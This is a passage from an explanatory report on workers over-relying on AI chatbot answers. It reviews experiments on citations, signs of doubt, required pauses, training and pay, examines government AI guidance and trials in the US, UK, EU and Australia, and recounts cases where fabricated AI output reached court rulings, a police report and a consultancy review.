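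Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may simply be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly. Even people who opened a link still answered incorrectly 63% of the time in these cases, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

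*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports even less interest in references, based on a smaller set of observations. People clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, and did both less often on the other platforms. At the other extreme, the control group in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues opened links for more than half of the questions, perhaps because the screen displayed the checking tools so prominently.

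People also overstate how much they read. In the 2024 medical experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on links for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers, but participants said they had based their own answers on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72%. One participant said they assumed the AI was right if a link's title agreed with it.

### What the links lead to

Invented references have become fairly rare in some medical uses. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), which tested how well chatbots find medical studies, found 23 citations that matched no real publication. Among 7,676 that matched a study, 3.0% had errors in details such as the year or lead author.

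A more common problem is citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on biomedical research questions and used two AI judges to assess whether cited papers supported the sentences that cited them. One judge estimated that 15.9% of the real citations did not, and the other estimated 10.6%. Models differed widely. The judges' estimates were 13.1% and 7.6% for DeepSeek-V4 and above 56% for GLM-5.1, though that model gave only 97 real citations. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support further into a paper.

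An employee who clicks a link, sees that the paper exists and closes it has therefore checked the part least likely to be wrong, and would learn much more by reading the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models with web search on questions whose answers can go out of date. Of the 33 citations in outdated answers, 27 didn't support the claim, compared with only six of the 694 in current answers. If each citation stood for one answer, a reader who compared every claim with its source would catch 82% of the outdated answers, missing the six whose sources supported them, and would wrongly suspect fewer than 1% of the current ones. Few expressions of doubt could distinguish outdated answers from current ones as well.

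Models don't always open the pages either. Given the same search results, the models in this test answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening any page. Answers based only on the short extracts in the search results had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for answers that drew on the pages themselves.

Chatbot answers can cite so many sources that checking them all takes a long time. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, and found that each product's English answers had a median of 10 to 12 citations. ChatGPT's average was 32 because a few answers had very long lists. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), ten models produced 112,000 responses with an average of about 11 citations each. At a minute per source, checking 11 sources takes 11 minutes. If an error leads to three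 hours of rework, checking every source saves time only when more than 6% of answers are wrong, even if the checks catch every error.

Checking one claim against one passage would take less effort. Some people interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred source excerpts tied to specific claims over a bare link. A longer list of links is not a substitute for such excerpts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that how often chatbots cited sources for news answers was not related to how accurate they were.

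Asking a chatbot to check references can make matters worse. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them invalid, and allowed the models to search online. On average, they classified 38% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The only model to score above 50% flagged all the invalid references, but also 88% of the valid ones. Newer models may do better, but a person can search for a title in less than a minute.

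### Errors without a sign of doubt

Signs of doubt don't help with errors that a chatbot states confidently, like many of those in the programming tests described earlier. Developers could probably improve on this. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used a model's internal activity to predict how often it would answer a question correctly. The predictions were well calibrated, meaning that answers with a predicted 80% chance of being right were right about 80% of the time. The confidence that the model expressed in words didn't reflect this information. A company that could make a model's stated confidence match these predictions would have a much better basis for marking doubtful answers.

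But even a perfectly calibrated chatbot will make some errors with high confidence. Suppose it gives 90 answers with 97% confidence and 10 with 60%, and both figures are accurate. On average, 2.7 of the confident answers and four of the doubtful ones will be wrong. If the chatbot marks the 10 doubtful answers, a reader who checks only those will miss about 40% of the errors.

Telling people where a system tends to fail can cover some of these, because the information comes from testing the system, not from its own confidence. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, using simulated image and text classifiers instead of a chatbot. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases of one difficult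 type and one of five of another. For difficult cases, some participants saw a message about how often the AI was right on similar ones.

People with the AI and these messages were more accurate than people without any AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, which people labeled well on their own. The messages did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI alone in any of the three tasks. They helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. Participants identified these less accurately with the AI alone than without it, and adding the messages eliminated that loss in accuracy.

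On hotel reviews, the messages didn't significantly improve accuracy on the difficult types. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so anyone who always chose the opposite verdict on these would have been right about 80% of them. Few participants can have done this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it.

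Much of the improvement came from cases without a message, where people relied on the AI more. That was sensible because the AI was right in 95% of those cases. Relying on it more in such cases would be a mistake in an office that had tested its chatbot on only a few kinds of questions, since staff might take the lack of a message as a sign that the answer was safe. The doubts in the 2024 medical experiment seem to have had the opposite effect, making people more careful about unmarked answers too.

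A message for office staff could also say, for example, that the chatbot often gets spending thresholds wrong and that the current ones are in the procurement regulation. A procurement officer would then know which figure to check and where, even if the answer expressed no doubt about it. Someone would have to test the chatbot to find such errors, and test it again whenever the model changed.

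## Required pauses, training and personal stakes

Without changing the chatbot's text, an employer can also make people think before they see an answer, train them, or give them more to gain from being right.

### Thinking before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and short "time-outs" to interrupt a first impression before it becomes a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested both the ingredient and the replacement, with a short explanation. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

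Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers grouped them.

| Share who found the right ingredient to replace | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
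|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced the share of people who chose it from 64% to 48%. People without AI still did much better on these meals.

Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so forcing probably made people do worse on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right, so by the break-even rule it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of answers are wrong. With a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would lower accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, though, and the real one could be zero or twice as large.

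Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The evidence for this is mainly correlations between ratings and performance. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the drops in trust (from 3.91 to 3.72) and in willingness to use the system often (from 3.78 to 3.62) were not statistically significant.

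The drops were larger among people who enjoy demanding mental work (a high "need for cognition"). These people also seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%, compared with a nonsignificant rise from 3% to 6% for everyone else. The two groups gained about equally at finding just the right ingredient (21 and 17 points).

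Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people with a low need for cognition over-rely more, but its results suggest the opposite. Among people who saw the suggestion immediately, those with a high need for cognition chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, and the others 50%. The others chose it less often because they made more mistakes of their own, not because they were better at spotting the AI's.

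Bo and colleagues tested implicit answers, a stricter form of forcing, which led people to disregard much of the good advice on the jar estimates.

### Forcing in writing tasks

Most experiments on over-reliance ask people to choose between right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that people who write with a chatbot want to keep going without interruption. They may therefore be less willing to put up with measures that force them to stop and think.

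In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a multinational company to answer eight typical human resources questions, on topics such as maternity leave and travel expenses. For each question, participants had a company document of about 555 words and a draft answer from a language model. Four of the eight drafts were false. On half of the tasks, one group had to write an answer before seeing the draft, a second had to read the document first, and a third saw highlighting on the sentences in the document that most resembled the draft.

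None of these designs significantly reduced the use of false drafts or the harm they did to the finished answers. But participants used only 13% of the false drafts, compared with 92% of the good ones, so there was little use left to reduce. People in other experiments have rarely told good answers from bad so well. The researchers had told everyone that the AI might be inaccurate and that they should "verify against the reference document". The conditions for such an instruction seem close to ideal, because it named a single short source that was already on the screen and usually contained the answer. Since every participant saw the instruction, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

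Some of the failures were odd. One participant, answering a question about booking a hotel for a private trip, kept the draft's false statement that employees may use the corporate credit card, then added the correct sentence about using a personal one. Another, who had to write an answer before seeing the draft, first apologized for not having the information, then replaced the apology with the draft's false claim.

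Writing first also annoyed people. One participant complained that it is "always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that the effort made people rely on the AI more once they no longer had to write first. In tasks without that requirement, the write-first group used 61% of the drafts and the highlighting group used 42%. The evidence for a difference is weak, since each group had only about 11 people and the p-value was 0.09.

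### Training people to use chatbots and to doubt them

Training people to get more out of a chatbot can backfire when the chatbot is bad at the task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong. The consultants had to use interview comments and financial data to write a memo recommending a course of action, with reasons. According to MIT Sloan, those who used GPT did 13 percentage points worse than those without AI, and those who also got an overview of how to write prompts did 24 points worse.

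Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people "switch off their brains" and follow the AI. That could explain the first gap, but not the further 11 points. Perhaps better prompts produced more persuasive wrong memos, or the consultants took the training as a sign that the tool suited the task. The results date from 2023 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026), and a current model might solve the problem. The risk would then apply to tasks the current model does badly. The experiment shows that prompt training can make people less likely to reject wrong advice, but because the AI was usually wrong on this task, it doesn't show how training affects their use of good advice.

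Teaching people about a chatbot's weaknesses does not necessarily work either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations, according to a University of Warwick summary.

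The students learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but reading about language models doesn't teach anyone to find the mistake in a math puzzle. Practice may work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then predicted whether a given prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did 40 students who hadn't attended.

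Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Workshop students accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, while other students accepted 66.7%. The two groups accepted the good prompts about equally often. After using a poor prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. Their judgments of whether an answer was correct also varied more with the quality of the prompt, as they should have, and their final scores were modestly higher.

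This looks like better discrimination between sound and faulty answers, with little general increase in doubt. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test. The faults also came from incomplete prompts. A follow-up question to the same chatbot can fix such faults, but it would help much less with an invented regulation. Clerc and colleagues state that the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

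Even a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice. Knowing about AI may also make people overconfident. In a study of about 500 people who used AI on a reasoning test, those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. One of the researchers, Welsch, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "AI literacy might be very technical". The link between literacy and less accurate self-judgment is a correlation, and in the browser experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more chatbot terms were better at resisting wrong answers.

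A course on checking would have people practice on answers like those they get at work, with the relevant regulation or ledger open beside them. A trial in Chongqing, which the AEA RCT Registry lists as completed in August 2026, comes closer to this. Researchers taught some of 480 vocational students a step-by-step procedure for evaluating AI advice over four weekly sessions, then withdrew the support to see whether the students kept using the procedure. Other classes used AI without learning the procedure, so the comparison can separate its effect from the effect of using a chatbot.

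### Paying for right answers

People who know how to check an answer may still not bother. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for uncritically adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they tested whether money and feedback would reduce it. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles that tend to have a tempting wrong answer, along with an optional chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right.

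| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right* | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong* | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

*Only puzzles on which the participant opened the chat.

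Pay and feedback raised both correct acceptance and correct rejection, so by the break-even rule they help however accurate the chatbot is. Much of the improvement probably came from people working harder on the puzzles, since the paid group improved even more on the puzzle they did without a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, they did 19 points worse than when working alone, compared with 12 points worse for the unpaid group. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers that they looked up.

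Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, and the feedback may have taught people that the study's chatbot was wrong half the time. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same feedback would mostly reward people for following it.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the money at stake. They asked about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI got wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In one experiment with 843 people, some earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question.

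Among people who could ask the AI, the stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six questions and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. The share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, but people with the same stakes and no AI gave that answer 41% of the time. On these figures, people with the AI lost about six cents per question, when answering "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. People might expect an AI to know film trivia, so they weren't necessarily careless. The stakes made people reject more bad advice, but the AI gave no good advice, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to it.

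In the next experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues showed the advice automatically. With money at stake, people answered "I don't know" 7% of the time, about as often as when they had to request the advice. This compares separate experiments, but it suggests that making people click a button to see the advice, one of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment, does little to curb their reliance on it.

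An employer could also make staff explain why they accepted an answer, or sign off on it. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate compared people who had to do either with people who didn't. The consultants had to give reasons for their recommendation, and the AI still misled them. Lawyers routinely sign what they file, yet there have been more than a thousand cases of fabricated material. Nobody knows how many more there would be if lawyers didn't sign.

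### Time, dislike and ways around

The experiments recorded little about how people evade these measures, so the last column here is mostly a matter of judgment.

| Measure | Bad advice rejected | Good advice followed | Time it takes | Easy ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, answering first or clicking a button | More | Probably somewhat less | 30 seconds per answer for the wait | Look at another window, type anything, always click |
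| Writing or reading first | No clear change | No clear change | A large part of the task | Write a token sentence, scroll past the document |
| Prompt training | Less | Unknown | A short session | None needed |
| A text about ChatGPT's limits | No clear change | Less | A few minutes | Skim it |
| A practical workshop | Possibly more | Unknown | Two hours | Forget it |
| Pay and feedback | More | Slightly more | Little for staff, much for whoever grades the work | Choose easier tasks |

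Pay and feedback have the best results but would be the hardest to introduce in an office. Shaw and Nave could give immediate feedback because they knew the right answer to every puzzle. To do the same, an employer would have to check every memo, which would leave staff little reason to check them. Checking a sample is more realistic, but the feedback would come later and less often than in the experiment.

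Training takes time only once, but people may forget it, and none of these experiments tested them months later. Forcing takes time with every answer, and a user who dislikes it can switch to a chatbot without it. A 30-second wait on each of 100 answers adds up to 50 minutes. If five of those answers are wrong and each resulting error sets the user back three hours, the rates from the meal experiment imply that forcing prevents about one error but causes about five mistakes on answers people would otherwise have got right. The wait then saves time overall only if each of those five mistakes sets the user back less than about 25 minutes.

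Employees also need time to check answers. When Shaw and Nave gave people only 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy fell from 52% to 39%. People who opened the chat followed fewer of its right answers (67%, down from 80%) and rejected about as few of its wrong ones as before. If an employer requires a pause but expects the same number of finished memos, employees may just rush after the pause.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in selected cases, such as when the AI is unsure, and so do Ashktorab and colleagues. In the earlier example of a cue that marked 12.5 of every 100 answers, 24% of the marked answers were wrong, just above the 21% at which forcing becomes worthwhile. Requiring a 30-second wait on only the marked answers would take about six minutes per 100 answers, instead of 50 minutes if every answer required one. Staff who seldom had to wait would also have less reason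 to look for a way around it.

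## Public offices that give every employee a chatbot

Three weeks after O'Neill's email, HHS published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, dated September 30, 2025. In it, O'Neill and the acting head of AI, Clark Minor, called for a "try-first" culture. Their sample measures for the workforce were the share of time saved in each role, the number of active users, and satisfaction and proficiency. They also promised training for different jobs and some way of tracking the quality of the tools, but none of the sample measures counts errors or checks.

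HHS reserves its strictest controls for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could significantly affect health, individual rights or public trust. These uses require testing before deployment and an independent review. Having ChatGPT summarize a grant rule probably doesn't count as high-impact, even if another employee later relies on the summary to refuse a grant.

The instruction to verify has changed little since O'Neill's email. In March 2026, the Indian Health Service (IHS), the part of HHS that provides care to Native Americans, sent its staff a two-page notice, *AI Tools for HHS* (2026). It lists ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as cleared for daily use, but not Claude, which HHS had added in November. IHS told staff to "question information generated using AI" and look out for anything inaccurate or biased, and said they were responsible for accurate work with or without these tools. It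 gave no method for checking, but its security advice was much more practical. IHS listed the two web addresses to use, advised staff to bookmark them and gave an email address for reporting suspicious links.

About 80% of staff at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), also part of HHS, use AI. FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026) reports that the agency's chief information officer, Patrick Newbold, said usage doesn't show whether the technology improves anything for the people CMS serves, and that the agency would look at outcomes instead. Outcomes would be a better test, depending on which ones the agency chooses. Newbold's example was moving the agency's computing to several cloud providers, which is unrelated to whether staff pass on false answers.

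HHS may soon be able to find out. In June 2026 it asked companies for ideas on a pilot of more advanced AI for up to 1,000 "power users", with an option to extend it to 10,000. The department wants "operational evidence that cannot be obtained from paper market research", according to Nextgov/FCW's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* (2026). The things it wants to observe include how people use the tools and what controls are necessary. HHS could also track whether people open the sources, and it could include some answers known to be wrong, as researchers did with the radiologists in a working clinic.

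### StateChat

The State Department built its own chatbot, StateChat, for sensitive but unclassified information. It started with 150 testers, and more than 62,000 people had used it by June 2026, according to Smith's *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page sponsored by two technology companies, reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, but that employees still need to understand when to question its answers. New foreign service officers now learn the rules for AI at the start of their training.

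Training on that scale is much more than a staff email, but the number of people trained doesn't show whether they practiced judging and fixing answers, as the students in the French workshop did.

StateChat now includes a formerly separate tool that answers questions from the department's manual and handbook, which could make checking easier. If an answer about travel allowances comes with the passage it is based on, an employee can compare the two in perhaps a minute. Without the passage, she has to search a very long manual and may not know that the answer came from there.

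### The British guidance

The UK government's draft guidance is more specific about what to check. *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, which the Government Digital Service published in late September 2026, makes civil servants responsible for any content or decisions they make using AI. They must review all of it and check that the facts are right, that it treats groups of people fairly, and that it contains no stereotypes or discriminatory language. They must also be ready to explain any decision and tell people that they used AI.

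For checking facts, the draft guidance suggests asking for sources and confirming figures. Asking for sources means prompting the chatbot again, and it helps only if the official then opens them. The draft also advises officials to use as few prompts as possible, keep them short and choose the smallest model that will do, for example GPT Instant instead of GPT Thinking. An official who follows this advice to save energy has a reason not to send another prompt asking for sources.

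The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had that part of the guidance changed within about a week, as Koopman reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (2026). Newspapers had picked up the guidance's remark that there is no need to thank a chatbot, and Narayan objected that the page discouraged staff from using AI. The new version kept the official's responsibility and the checks for inaccuracy, bias and unfairness. A government that wants staff to use AI more and make the same checks on every answer is also asking them to spend more time checking.

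The fairness check can catch a stereotype in a letter, but not a bias that shows only across hundreds of letters. For that, the draft has a more useful rule, which requires staff to report inaccurate, biased or harmful content to the developers, though it covers only products that a department has built itself. Together, 300 reports might show a pattern that one report could not, such as the chatbot repeatedly getting the same allowance wrong. The developers could then fix it or tell staff which answers to check.

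Other offices also put the duty on the user. The US Department of Energy makes users ultimately responsible for the accuracy of every AI output they rely on. The California Department of General Services' *ACCEPTABLE USE OF GenAI* requires state employees to "review and verify GenAI output for relevance" before use, to reduce risks such as hallucinations. "Relevance" is an odd word to use here, because an invented regulation can still be relevant.

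Holding the employee responsible for errors could encourage checking by giving her more to lose. In the earlier example, with 10% of answers wrong, a four-minute check was worth an employee's time only if she bore at least 44% of the loss. But an office can hold her responsible only for errors that someone traces to her. If it traces one in four, the consequences of each traced error would have to be about 1.8 times the loss (0.44/0.25) to make the check worth her time. Most false sentences in memos are probably never traced to the people who wrote them.

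### The European rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places part of the duty on the company that supplies the system. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

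High-risk systems are mostly those intended for uses listed in the Act, which include assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits, recruiting staff, and various tasks in policing, asylum and the courts. The list does not include a general chatbot supplied for drafting and summarizing. An authority that adapts such a chatbot to assess benefit claims can become a provider, with a provider's duties. It's less clear what happens when a single official pastes a claimant's file into the chatbot and asks whether the claimant qualifies. The Act was written to protect this kind of decision, but nobody designed or registered a system for making it.

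For chatbots in general, the Act mainly requires disclosure. Blanchard and colleagues summarize Article 50 as requiring that AI-generated content be identifiable and that people be informed they are using an AI, which an official who opens ChatGPT already knows.

The wording of Article 14 also makes its effect uncertain. Several of the warning experiments found that awareness alone may not change decisions, and a provider might try to meet the requirement with a paragraph in the manual. The power to override an answer, and the training and authority that Article 26 adds, are more useful once an official has found an error, but they don't help her find it.

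### What the trials measured

Governments have evaluated chatbots on a large scale, but mostly by asking the users. Between September and December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot, but these headline findings include no error rate.

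The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller evaluation with 1,000 Copilot licenses and published it in 2025. Of the respondents, 22% said they had noticed hallucinations, 43% said they had not, and 11% were unsure. The researchers also watched some people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Users summarized reports faster and better than non-users. They made slides faster but worse, and they analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although participants who kept diaries had reported saving time on data analysis. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

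Australia's government tried Copilot with about 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024. In its evaluation, the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) reported that participants estimated that Copilot saved them up to an hour on tasks such as summarizing and writing a first draft. It also concluded that checking and editing the output canceled out some of the time saved.

| Trial | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
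| UK government, Copilot | 26 minutes saved a day, by users' estimates | No rate in the headline findings |
| UK Department for Business and Trade, Copilot | Savings on some tasks, a loss on data analysis | 22% noticed hallucinations; quality compared on a few set tasks |
| Australian government, Copilot | Up to an hour saved on some tasks, by users' estimates | Time spent checking, but not how many errors got through |
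| State Department, StateChat | 1.6 hours saved a week per task, by users' estimates | Poor answers and checking time, as reasons for saving nothing |

The 22% is the share of people who noticed an error, so it isn't an error rate. Someone who never checks will report no hallucinations, and if the department taught its staff to check better, the figure would probably go up. The set tasks are better evidence because someone other than the user judged the work. They also suggest that users can be wrong about whether they saved time, as well as how much.

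StateChat's figures come from a survey in August and September 2025. Of the 3,700 employees who began it, 2,706 answered enough questions to be counted. Among regular users, 90% reported saving time. Participation was voluntary, and satisfied users may well have been more likely to respond. The department itself cautioned against drawing statistical conclusions from the results, according to Smith.

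Accounts of the results have tended to omit this caution. One example is *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a US government fund that put $18.2 million into the project. It reports a saving of two hours a week per user and projects a total saving for 2026 of nearly 2 million hours, worth $94 million. The weekly and annual savings are hard to reconcile. If all 62,000 employees saved two hours a week, the total would be more than 6 million hours a year. Spread over all of them, 2 million hours comes to about 37 minutes a week each. The fund may have counted only the most common tasks or the most regular users.

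Either figure leaves limited time for checking. If each check takes four minutes, two hours a week would allow 30 checks, or six per working day, and 37 minutes would allow about nine a week. The 26 minutes a day saved in the British trial would be enough for six or seven checks a day. If a civil servant asks Copilot 20 questions a day, checking every answer would take 80 minutes, about three times what she saves. Checking only the one answer in eight that carried a useful sign of doubt, as in the earlier example, would take 10 minutes and leave her with 16 of the 26 minutes saved.

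These would be additional checks if users had already subtracted the time they spent checking from the savings they reported. Some evidently had, since StateChat users who saved no time gave verification as one of the reasons. The survey also leaves out any hours that a check saves a colleague. An office that judges a chatbot by reported time savings will therefore count careless use as success.

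The State Department's playbook recommends the department's approach to other agencies and advises them to measure a chatbot's impact with surveys and focus groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). These are good ways to learn that people dislike a tool or can't fit it into their work, but they can't uncover errors that no participant has noticed. To find those, someone would have to compare a few hundred finished documents with their sources.

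### Experiments with officials

Most experiments on reliance use students or paid online participants. Civil servants could behave differently because they know the rules they apply and may face an appeal or an audit. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts and were given a prediction about each teacher from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information about the teachers could contradict the prediction.

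Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than they follow a human expert who gives the same prediction. None of their three experiments found this automation bias. Their question is narrower than whether people follow bad advice, because an official who believed every prediction from either source would show no automation bias by this test. The result resembles the experiment in which physicians were misled about equally by wrong advice from an AI and from a human.

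They also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher if the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Unlike the causes of discrimination described earlier, this one could persist even if the predictions were equally reliable for every group, because people would still doubt some predictions and accept others. A general instruction to be skeptical might make this worse if officials mainly doubt the answers that surprise them.

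The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families, and had used a discriminatory algorithm to select cases. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness changed their behavior, but that awareness came from a national scandal. The civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in other ways, so their training or experience may explain the result.

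A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence on how people respond to right and wrong advice. Staff there who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computed risk score for the family and decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, the fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

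Nobody had told them the scores were faulty, so a general warning can't explain this. But they had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, so they had other ways to judge the risk. A chatbot user often has less information to check the answer against, especially an official who asks for a summary of a file she hasn't read.

### Errors that reached official documents

Fabricated material has appeared in court orders, a police report and a government review. This happened even where AI was completely banned, as well as where no one seems to have applied any rule on checking.

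In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. In October, the judges explained the errors to Senator Chuck Grassley. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, although Neals had forbidden his staff to use generative AI for research or drafting. A law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to help draft an order, and the court had issued the draft before the usual review.

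Neals replaced his spoken ban with a written policy. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print out the cases cited and attach them to the draft. A missing printout is easy to see, whereas ignoring an instruction to verify citations leaves no trace. The attached cases also make the draft quicker for the next reader to check. The second clerk still matters because the printouts don't guarantee that anyone reads the cases, and a clerk in a hurry could attach a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

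The British police case involved the same kind of assistant that the government had tested on its civil servants. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, partly on the basis of a West Midlands Police report. The report cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he wrote to them that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired within days.

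Anyone who looked up West Ham's past fixtures would have found the error in a minute. But the people who might have checked received the claim in a police document, and they had no particular reason to doubt a football result in it. Even Guildford evidently didn't know where the claim came from. The draft British guidance says staff should tell people when they have used AI, which would help if the note stays attached to the claim as it moves between documents. A note on the cover saying that AI was used somewhere in a 40-page report would be another general warning.

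An office can also receive fabricated material without using a chatbot itself. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalizes jobseekers for breaking benefit rules. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, refunded part of the fee and maintained that its recommendations still stood. Rules for the department's staff would not have prevented this unless they covered checking contractors' work.

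Outsiders found the errors in all of these incidents: opposing lawyers, people scrutinizing a controversial ban, and an academic who knew the literature. Documents that no outsider has reason to check could contain similar errors, so the known incidents are a poor guide to how common such errors are. These incidents are also biased toward invented court cases, books and football matches, which are easy to prove false. A summary that leaves out an important condition would be much harder to catch.

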